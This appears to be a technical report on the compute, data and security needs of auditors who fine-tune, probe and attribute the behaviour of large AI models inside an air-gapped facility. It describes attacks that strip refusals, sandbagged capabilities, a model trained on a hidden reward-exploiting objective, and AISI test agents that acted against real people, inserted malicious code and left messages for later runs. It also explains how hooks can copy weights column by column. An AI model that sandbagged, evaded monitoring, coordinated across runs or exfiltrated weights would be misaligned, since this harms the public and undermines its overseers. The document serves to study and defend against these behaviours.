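Ordinary fine-tuning needs examples of correct answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers, so researchers can use it on tasks that they can't do themselves. A typical training step goes as follows:

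1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A grader scores them. It may be a program that runs code, a list of known solutions, or another model.
3. The training software compares each answer's score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the weights, or the adapter, to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. It copies the changes to the software that writes the answers, and the next step begins.

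Generating the model's answers can take most of the training time. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at Inclusion AI trained Ring-1T, a model with 1 trillion parameters. Each step of the main stage used 480 problems with 8 answers each, and each answer could be up to 65,536 tokens long, for a maximum of about 252 million tokens per step. Generating and training on that many tokens with the reference model would take at least 45 GPU-hours, so 100 steps would occupy 64 GPUs for about three days at best.

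Smaller runs can still have a large effect. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes 12 hours of LoRA training on 64 GB300s, each with 277 GiB of usable memory. Each of the 60 steps used 64 answers of at most 4,096 tokens. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 13 to 23 out of 30. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit, because correct solutions that exceeded it counted as wrong. The run used 768 GPU-hours, although the arithmetic would take less than 10 hours on one H100 at the assumed speed. Estimates of GPU time based on arithmetic alone are therefore of little use for reinforcement learning.

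Other groups have used less hardware. In December 2025, the research group Mind Lab trained Kimi K2 with LoRA on 64 H800s and got results close to those of training every weight, according to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*. xyzlabs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports that SphereLab has since fitted models of this size on a single server with eight B200s.

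| Source | Model | Training | GPUs | Time | GPU memory per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | All weights (estimated minimum) | 288 A100s | – | 22 GB |
| KrASIA | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | LoRA | 64 H800s | – | 5 GB |
| LMSYS | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | LoRA | 64 GB300s | 12 hours | 7 GB |
| xyzlabs | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Orbit, SphereLab's software | 8 B200s | – | 1.5 GB |

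Rules of thumb from small models can greatly overestimate the memory that large runs need. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 15 to 25 GB per billion parameters for reinforcement learning with LoRA, several times what the large runs used. The large runs used less partly because they stored the fixed weights at 4 bits when generating answers. In the LMSYS run, the generation and training software also took turns on the same GPUs.

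Using one program to generate answers and another to train the model can cause errors in mixture-of-experts models. Jiang gives the example of a router that scores one expert at 0.501 and another at 0.499. A rounding difference in the training program can reverse the order, so that the program adjusts an expert that had no part in the answer. The remedy is to record which experts each token used and force the training program to use the same ones. The facility should have a working training set-up for the exact model before the visit starts, so that the visiting team doesn't have to find such faults itself. *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes the problems with memory, distributed loading and stability that Patronus AI had to fix when it trained a 4-bit model with 744 billion parameters to play Super Mario Bros.

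### Whether safeguards survive

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of safeguards, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, including training on harmful examples, training on harmless data, and changing the model's internal representations. For each pair of model and attack, they searched 40 combinations of settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. They excluded any attacked version that had lost more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model may agree to every request but give no useful help. Without this rule, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

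At least one attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The five models with special defences did little better than the others. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so being larger did not protect them.

A weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. One defence, with its settings tuned against a weakened attack, cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence brought any model below 0.82. An auditor who tries only one or two attack settings therefore has very little evidence that the safeguards hold.

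The search for settings also makes this work compute-intensive. Nine attacks with 40 combinations of settings each require 360 runs. If each run and its tests took half an hour on 40 GPUs, testing the reference model would take seven and a half days. An auditor with a week of access would have to choose a few attacks in advance.

Some models resist fine-tuning attacks for longer because they never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford removed texts related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, which AISI says is more than ten times the resistance of defences added after training. An auditor who stops a test after a few hundred steps therefore can't learn what a patient attacker could achieve. Repeating the longest attack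 on the reference model would take only about 40 GPU-hours of arithmetic.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Removing refusals shows what a model is willing to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to make gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as possible before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time who could not build such a model from scratch.

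They used reinforcement learning throughout. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and in-house data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges in a sandbox with a command line.

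The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, but the trained model still scored below o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on three of four in-house biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. Its scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated company networks, it scored zero unless it received hints. Imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several attempts added no more than four percentage points.

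OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the model had not reached the "High" threshold in either area. A model at that threshold would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but the company did not release the modified versions.

The study is a good template, but its result is a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have increased the model's capabilities. They also found little benefit from OpenAI's filtering, which appears to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. The results probably differ because OpenAI filtered less thoroughly. It roughly halved several biology datasets, which probably left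 enough for the model to learn from.

A visiting team would struggle to match this effort. The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount, but it gives a sense of scale. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 400,000 GPU-hours, or almost nine months on 64 GPUs. OpenAI's staff also had the company's own training software and biology data.

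An air gap would also hinder this research, though much more for biology than for hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, so a facility without an internet connection would need a large offline collection of documents instead. In the hacking work, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

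Later tests of stronger models haven't always included this kind of training. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in 2026 without tuning the open ones for the tests. AISI said this might slightly underestimate the open models' abilities.

### Bringing out hidden abilities

Training to reveal hidden abilities can take much less compute. In the sandbagging game, one correct demonstration per test was enough. However, Taylor and colleagues found that training the models to comply with harmful requests did not reveal the hidden abilities, so removing refusals cannot replace training on the task itself.

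A model that reasons at length may have a distinctive style, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as an alternative when the auditor can grade answers reliably. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model gives, so it cannot bring out a hidden capability if the model never makes a serious attempt during training.

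Two papers suggest that revealing hidden capabilities may not always require training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used activation steering on eleven models that underperformed unless they received a password. On multiple-choice questions, steering recovered the hidden ability as well as fine-tuning did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead intervened on selected attention heads, which had little effect on accuracy when the model was answering honestly.

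If these methods work on larger models, an auditor could run them on the 16 to 32 H100s that run the reference model, without creating a new set of weights. But the steering experiments used only password-locked models with at most 32 billion parameters. For now, it makes sense to try steering first and keep fine-tuning as the standard for comparison.

### What a limited form of training can miss

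LoRA needs about a fifth of the GPUs that training every weight does, and in TamperBench attacks with LoRA were almost as strong, with an average harmfulness score of 0.81 compared with 0.82 for full training. Thinking Machines found no difference between the two methods on small and medium-sized datasets, or in reinforcement learning, where even LoRA of rank 1 was enough.

Thinking Machines' explanation is based on how much information training provides. In reinforcement learning, each answer provides roughly one bit, indicating whether it was good. One experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 answers each therefore provided about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters. Training on examples provides much more information, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the data exceed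 the adapter's capacity.

By this reasoning, LoRA should be adequate for removing refusals or revealing an ability the model already has. It is less likely to be adequate for teaching the model a large body of new knowledge, such as the material a developer filtered out. But adapters for very large models are also large. A rank-32 adapter for Kimi K2 has 32 billion parameters, which is many more than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, so capacity may not be the limit even for teaching new knowledge. No one has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack on a model that size.

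LoRA and full fine-tuning also seem to change a model differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, and that these directions cause the model to forget some of what it had already learned. Models modified by the two methods can therefore score the same on the trained task but behave differently on other tasks.

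A remote fine-tuning interface may impose further limits, such as rejecting dangerous training data, restricting the number of examples, or adapting only some of the layers. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention layers works clearly worse than adapting the MLPs, even with the same number of trained parameters. The interface may also rule out custom objectives, such as training the model against a probe's score.

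A successful LoRA attack proves that the safeguards can fail, so no further training is necessary. If the attack fails, full fine-tuning might still defeat the safeguards. The auditor could then ask the developer to try both methods on a smaller model with the same safeguards, and to fully fine-tune the large model only if the results differ.

### Models, test data and graders

Besides GPUs, this research needs other versions of the model. A version without refusal training saves the auditor from removing the refusals and gives a quick first estimate of dangerous abilities. A base checkpoint, saved before the model learned to act as an assistant, helps show whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it. An attacker with stolen files might start from either version.

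The test data can be hazardous, because questions about making biological weapons come with reference answers. Training demonstrations are even more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning datasets and methods of getting past safeguards could aid misuse if they leaked. The facility should store them separately from ordinary research data, restrict them to named people, and record every use. Visitors may also want to keep their test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the next model to answer them.

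Good tests take a lot of expert work. For one biology test, OpenAI had specialists write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. It kept 52 procedures, with three questions on each, and had 12 people with doctorates answer a set of the questions for comparison. A visiting team can't produce such a test during a short stay.

Researchers also need to plan for grading. A program can check a hacking challenge, but free-form answers about biology need experts or another model. That model must run inside the facility and process dangerous text without refusing. A small trained grader may fit on one GPU, whereas one the size of the reference model needs another 16 H100s at 4 bits. If the grader is unreliable, reinforcement learning will teach the model being trained to exploit the grader's mistakes, and the rising score will be weak evidence of the hidden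 ability.

### Tracking and destroying modified models

A version of the model without refusals, or with extra training in hacking, is more useful to a criminal than the original, and one project can create hundreds of these dangerous versions. The reference model's full weights take up 2 TB, and a checkpoint for resuming training with Adam takes up about 14 TB. A LoRA adapter with 32 billion parameters takes up only 64 GB, which fits on a memory card.

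Adapters need the same protection as the original weights. An adapter is useless without those weights, but a thief may obtain them elsewhere or later. Although an adapter that only removes refusals would save the thief little effort, one trained for weeks on expert data could be worth more than anything else the researchers produce.

Modified models can also cause harm during testing. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 hacking tests on several models with internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. Another left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of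 lasting harm.

An air gap would have blocked the actions on the internet, but an agent inside a facility could still interfere with other researchers' files or leave messages for the next run. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute is now adding monitoring that can stop a running test. A facility should add this kind of monitoring for modified models and give each test its own network and temporary storage.

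It should also keep a register of modified models. Each entry should list which model the version came from, what data and method produced it, where all the copies are, who may load it, and when staff will destroy it. The register has to include backups and the checkpoints that training software saves automatically. If staff encrypt all copies of a version with a key used for nothing else, they can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key.

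Staff should also make sure nobody mistakes a modified model for the original. LMSYS computes a digital fingerprint of each block of adapter weights to confirm that the training and inference software hold the same version. The facility can use the same method to check that the original model is unchanged after each project.

Destroying a modified model makes it harder to check a disputed result. The facility can keep the training data, settings and software under restricted access and recreate the model if necessary, which takes a few GPU-hours for a short LoRA run. After a long reinforcement-learning run, it may be better to keep one encrypted copy until the developer has responded to the findings, and to set a fixed date for destroying it.

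## Analysing training data

Fine-tuning shows what a model can learn. The original training data shows what it learned from, and researchers can use that data in three ways:

- They can search the corpus for a text, for example to find out whether the model has already seen the questions in a safety test.
- They can try to attribute a behaviour to the training examples that caused it.
- They can audit the later stages of training, in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour with preference data, reinforcement-learning tasks and reward models.

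A corpus search needs large disks but no GPUs. Attribution over the whole corpus would take as much computation as training the model. The data from later stages of training is much smaller than the corpus, but developers may be least willing to show it.

### Searching the corpus

Reading 15 trillion tokens from disk for every search would take hours, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted texts are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so finding the first and last gives the number of occurrences. Each step of the search halves the list, so finding either one among 15 trillion positions takes about 44 steps.

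Infini-gram needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token's ID and 5 for its place in the sorted list. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 tokens, but Kimi models have a vocabulary of about 160,000. A facility would have to use up to 4 bytes for each ID or convert the text to a smaller vocabulary, which would probably produce somewhat more tokens.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index instead. It stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and a rearranged, compressed copy of the text, and computes the other entries during the search. The whole index is 44% of the size of the text. The table assumes 4 bytes of text per token, so the reference model's corpus is 60 TB of plain text.

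| Index for 15 trillion tokens | Token numbers | Index | Total | Time to build on one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix array, 2 bytes per token | 30 TB | 75 TB | 105 TB | 3 weeks |
| Suffix array, 4 bytes per token | 60 TB | 75 TB | 135 TB | 3 weeks or more |
| Compressed index | – | 26 TB | 26 TB | 9 weeks |

The times assume servers like those in the two papers, with 128 processor cores and 1 to 2 TB of memory. Both kinds of index can be split among many servers, so ten servers would finish in days. Infini-gram counts a string in about 20 milliseconds, while the compressed index takes up to 0.4 seconds for a short string and up to 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters. These delays are acceptable for a dozen researchers, and the compressed index saves about 100 TB of fast storage. Either index can be used to rebuild the corpus, so the facility has to protect it as carefully as the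 text.

Xu and colleagues used their index to check whether 24 common AI tests appeared in web data. Twelve did to a significant extent, and up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading test, appeared. A model trained on such data may score well because it remembers the answers. Researchers should run the same check on any test of dangerous abilities before they rely on the score. In a facility, they could search the model's training data instead of a general web crawl.

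### Tracing a response to its sources

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on infini-gram that starts from a model's response. It covers all 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and works as follows:

1. It finds the stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, ignoring any that are part of a longer match.
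2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response.

The tool runs on one server with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state storage. It processes a 458-token response in 4.5 seconds on average. For the reference model, the index would have about 30 parts instead of 12, so this might take 11 seconds on the same disks.

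A match shows that the text was in the data, but not that it caused the response. A failed search is only weak evidence that the text was absent, because OLMoTrace misses paraphrases and translations. Renaming the variables in code is enough to break up a match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), such renaming put OLMoTrace 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

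### Influence functions

Attribution methods try to estimate what would have happened if the training data had been different. The direct way to find out is to remove an example and train the model again, which would take 2 million GPU-hours per example for the reference model. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
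- z is a training example, L(z, θ) is the model's loss on it, and ∇L is the gradient of that loss.
- f is the behaviour to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and ∇f is its gradient. The raised T means that the two sides are multiplied number by number and added up.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves. It has one number for every pair of weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

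The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose an example has a gradient of 1 for each of two weights, but the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Counting the example more heavily in training then moves the second weight a hundred times as far as the first, because moving the first raises the loss on the other examples much faster. The minus sign appears because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

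The Hessian of a model with 1 trillion parameters has 10²⁴ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC:

1. Treat each layer's weight matrix separately and ignore interactions between layers.
2. Record how the layer's inputs vary together in one small matrix, and how the gradients at its outputs vary together in another. Assume that the two are independent.
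3. Use the small matrices to find directions in which the curvature can be treated separately, then measure the curvature along each direction.
4. Express the gradient of f in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus a small constant, and convert the result back.

One expert matrix in Kimi K2 has 14.7 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 216 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part with about 70 million numbers, which is still almost five times the number of weights. At the same ratio, EK-FAC would need about 19 TB for the whole reference model at 32 bits per number, so a visiting team would probably analyse only some of the layers. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP layers.

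The classical formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers don't train language models that far. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the result as the effect of a small change around the finished model. They expect it to miss larger effects, such as an example helping the model form a new circuit early in training.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examines which training texts led models to say that they did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction passage in which an AI called Hal seems lonely and asks the crew to stay. This suggests that the larger model was imitating fictional characters, which matters to safety researchers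 because imitation calls for a different response than a plan by the model to protect itself.

### What attribution costs

The calculation with H⁻¹ happens once per question. Most of the compute goes into calculating a gradient for every training example. By the 6-operation rule, this takes as many operations as training did, about 2.9 × 10²⁴ for the reference model, or 2 million GPU-hours.

A random sample of 0.1% of the corpus has 15 billion tokens and takes about 2,000 GPU-hours to analyse, or 31 hours on 64 GPUs. The sample is large enough to study a behaviour that millions of documents encourage. It will miss most of a small group of poisoned documents, since each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

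To save time, Grosse and colleagues first selected texts that shared distinctive words with the question, then computed gradients only for those. But a word filter can remove the abstract connections that make influence functions worth using. The Hal passage, for example, shares few words with the model's answer. They also handled dozens of questions in one pass over the data, which reduces the computation per question without excluding any texts.

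Another option is to store the gradients and reuse them. A full gradient for the reference model takes up to 2 TB per example, so researchers compress it by multiplying it by random matrices, which roughly preserves the products between gradients that the formula uses. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Its method, TrackStar, covered all 160 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the stored gradients took up 87 TB. At the same size per token, the reference model's corpus would need about 8 PB, and the 0.1% sample about 8 TB.

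*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients further. It kept each compressed gradient as the product of two short lists of numbers, so a 128 × 128 block shrinks from 16,384 numbers to 256. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the store took up 0.3 to 1.3 TB. Building it took up to 200 hours on two H200s. Scoring 1,000 questions against all the examples then took 4 to 14 minutes.

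The developer could avoid much of this computation by saving compressed gradients during training, when it computes gradients anyway. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a library that captures each example's gradient from an existing training program without changes to the training loop. These gradients would come from different points in training rather than from the finished model, so the visitors would need a method designed for them.

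### How well the estimates predict retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers train many models on different parts of the data and check whether the method's scores predict the differences between them. The test gives a correlation, which is 1 if the scores ranked the results perfectly and 0 if they were useless. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with 400 versions of GPT-2.

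| Method | What it needs | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A repeat of the training run, with saved intermediate states | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through every step of training, which makes it almost exact but impractical for the reference model's pretraining. It is more realistic for a short fine-tuning run that the team can repeat in the facility. For pretraining data, the practical methods are those that need only the final model, but they are much less accurate. Results also vary between experiments. Li and colleagues used a different training set-up on GPT-2 and measured 0.39 for EK-FAC and 0.34 for LoRIF.

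The largest published runs have hardly any direct evidence of this kind:

| Source | Largest model | Data covered | Evidence for the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | A fraction of the pretraining corpus | No retraining |
| Chang and colleagues, TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens of pretraining data | One extra training step |
| Li and colleagues, LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | One extra training step; retraining on GPT-2 only |
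| Quirke and colleagues, Bergson | 7 billion | 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data | Retraining without the top-ranked tokens |
| Liu and colleagues, dattri-LLM | 110 billion | 512 sequences, as a speed test | Retraining on models of up to 7 billion |

Retraining takes too much compute at the largest sizes. Even in a study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), it took about 5,700 GPU-hours. It takes less compute to train the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measure whether the behaviour becomes more likely. On factual questions, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's examples raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 points for documents chosen by BM25, a standard search method that matches words. But BM25 was much better at finding documents that stated the fact in question, with one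 in its top ten results 85% of the time, compared with 52% for TrackStar. Attribution is therefore better kept for questions about why a model behaves as it does, since a search engine is better at finding where the model could have read something.

Some researchers doubt that influence functions work on language models at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in behaviour. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also reports poor results for EK-FAC on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where repeating the calculation with the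 same settings sometimes gave different answers. That test used only 400 training examples, so there may have been few influential examples to find.

MAGIC's near-perfect score suggests that the approximations cause most of the error, at least for GPT-2. The result doesn't address the more basic objection, because the test measured loss on ordinary text and not a behaviour such as deception. *Under the Influence* (2026), a newer controlled study, doesn't settle the question for large models either, because it used small GPT-2 models with at most 5.6 billion tokens of data. It also used a single random seed, although influence estimates vary with the seed.

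For now, the highest-scoring examples are best treated as leads. If they are from the fine-tuning data, the team can remove them, repeat the run and see whether the behaviour disappears. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on material related to biological weapons. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

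### Auditing the later stages of training

Most of a model's training text is used in pretraining, but much of its behaviour as an assistant comes from later stages that use far less data. For OLMo 2, these stages used 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the total. If the reference model's later stages used the same amount, a suffix array of that data would take up about 11 GB. An AI model as large as the reference model could read all of it in about 70 GPU-hours, and computing gradients for every example would take about 210 GPU-hours. A visiting team can therefore examine all of this data instead of a sample. Reading this kind of data also let Lamerton and Roger find poisoned conversations when black-box audits had failed.

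Each kind of data needs a different check. Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one, so auditors can look for what the preferred answers have in common, such as flattery or length. Auditors can test a reward model, a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, by comparing its scores for two versions of the same answer that differ in one respect. This test requires the reward model's weights, or at least unlimited queries.

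Reinforcement-learning tasks are harder to audit because the model writes its own training text. To look for answers that scored well by cheating, auditors need the tasks, the grading programs, and a record of the answers and their scores. A long run can produce far more text than OLMo 2's later stages used. A hundred steps of the size used for Ring-1T could produce up to 25 billion tokens, so the developer may have kept only some of this text.

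Influence functions can help here too, even when no single correct answer can serve as f. Quirke and colleagues generate several responses, have another model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and use the scores to compute the gradient. They report that an earlier project used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Removing the examples the project found reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more.

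### The hidden-objective game

The best-known test of auditing with training data is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. The model first learned about the errors from made-up documents, which claimed, for instance, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. After further training taught it to exploit some of these errors, it also exploited others that it knew only from the documents.

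Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks through unusual prompts, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

We can't tell from the game how much of the success came from the data, because every team had either both the data and the weights or neither. The data probably helped a lot, since it included documents that described the errors in plain language, and a search for "reward model" could lead straight to them. A real model may pick up a bad objective that no document describes. But the data isn't always necessary, since the verbalizer built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later helped an AI agent investigate a similar model without it. A better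 experiment would give some teams only the data and others only the weights.

### What developers may not share

An air gap stops visitors from copying files, but it doesn't stop them from reading and remembering. Developers may therefore keep some data out of the facility, for several reasons:

- Personal data. Web pages and users' conversations contain names, addresses and medical details, and the developer may have promised to limit who can read them.
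- Licensed text. A contract may allow the developer to train on a publisher's archive but not to let outsiders search it.
- Trade secrets. The choice of sources, the filters and the reinforcement-learning tasks could help a competitor build a similar model.
- Missing records. The developer may have deleted checkpoints, old versions of the data, or the answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

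The developer can instead run searches on the visitors' behalf and return only the counts. The visitors then have to trust that the search covered everything, but they can test this by including strings that should be there, such as long, unusual passages that the model can recite word for word. If the search doesn't find those, the index is probably incomplete. Anyone who can run unlimited searches can also use the counts to reconstruct a document, by trying every possible next word and keeping the ones with a count above zero, so the developer would need to limit the number of searches or hide very low counts.

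Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse text that is too sensitive to share directly. A model inside the facility could read the later-stage data and report only how many examples look suspicious and why. It should be a different model from the one under audit, which might have learned to overlook the same problems. Alternatively, the developer could supply compressed gradients with document numbers but no text. The visitors could then calculate the scores themselves and ask to see only the 20 or so documents that matter most. The gradients may still reveal something about the text, so they would need protection too.

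Fully open models avoid these obstacles. The developers of OLMo and of Apertus, the 70-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used, have published their training data along with the weights. Researchers can develop and test their methods on these models before the visit, without a secure facility. But to find out whether someone poisoned a closed model's data, they need the developer's own records or a developer willing to search them.

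## Running research software without an internet connection

On an ordinary cluster, researchers download datasets and most of their software as they need them, and they get help from online AI assistants. Across an air gap, a visiting team has to request each download, and somebody else has to approve it and carry it out.

### One experiment, outside and inside

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a lie-detection probe works better on the last token before a reply than on the reply itself. The experiment needs a hook tool such as vLLM-Lens, a public dataset of true and false statements, and a couple of hundred lines of code.

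On an ordinary cluster, the researcher installs the tool with one command. The tool needs a newer version of vLLM, which needs a newer version of PyTorch (the library underneath most AI research code), and that version doesn't work with the cluster's GPU driver. Finding a combination that works takes three attempts and about an hour. The dataset downloads in minutes. A coding agent writes the script and fixes most of its own errors, and the researcher has a first result by the evening.

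Version conflicts cause the most trouble inside an air gap, because each installation attempt reveals only the next missing component. In *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*, kriyanshii, an engineer at India's space agency, describes working on isolated systems with a single connected machine for downloads. Software that built correctly on one system sometimes failed silently on an almost identical one, in some cases because a library several layers below the Python code was missing.

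The length of each wait depends on the site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, copies its store of Python packages to its classified network about every weekday morning. Ober, a practitioner who writes about disconnected systems, estimates that getting a new library can take 3 to 4 weeks in a classified environment with manual review, compared with 30 seconds at a start-up. The table applies waits of one day and three weeks to the experiment, and assumes that the researcher corrects the code ten times and that manual review takes a day per correction.

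| Step | Ordinary cluster | Air gap, daily package copy | Air gap, manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, three attempts | 1 hour | 3 days | 9 weeks |
| Dataset | 10 minutes | 1 day, in parallel | 3 weeks, in parallel |
| Writing the script | 1 hour with an AI agent | 1 hour with an agent inside | 1 day without one |
| Ten corrections | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 weeks |
| GPU time | Under 1 hour | Under 1 hour | Under 1 hour |
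| First result | Same day | Day 4 | After about 11 weeks |

More GPUs would not speed up any of this. A team with 20 working days of access could run several such experiments with the daily copy, but under manual review its access would end before the packages arrived.

### What the SL5 draft requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed published rules for this kind of site. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI developers, released this first draft in March 2026. The draft targets security level 5 and is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is voluntary and written mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, not a centre for visiting auditors.

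The draft divides the site into two zones: the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network, and weight enclaves within it. The enclaves isolate systems that need direct access to the weights, and the draft explicitly includes those used for fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. The rest of the network can run less dangerous models, as well as code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as that code stays in a confined environment with few privileges.

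The air gap keeps remote attackers out and stops programs inside from sending data to the internet. It works only if it has no exceptions, and package installation is an exception that is easy to overlook. MINT Research (2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In that case, an environment that OpenAI had called highly isolated was still connected to the internet through its package-installation system.

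Weight enclaves protect against an attacker who is already on the wider network, for example through an infected laptop or a careless employee. They contain as little software as possible, because every program is a possible way in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists existing flaws in machine-learning software and tampering with its supply chain among the ways to attack an AI developer. It also lists ways of reaching air-gapped networks, so a second barrier makes sense.

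Inside a weight enclave, only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run. This rule is meant to stop tampered software and to keep insiders from running their own programs. Interpretability code is especially hard to judge because hooks can copy weights. A researcher who can set the input of one of the model's matrices and record the output can copy that matrix one column at a time. If the first number of the input is 1 and the rest are 0, the output is the first column. Moving the 1 to each position in turn copies a matrix with 7,168 columns in 7,168 inputs.

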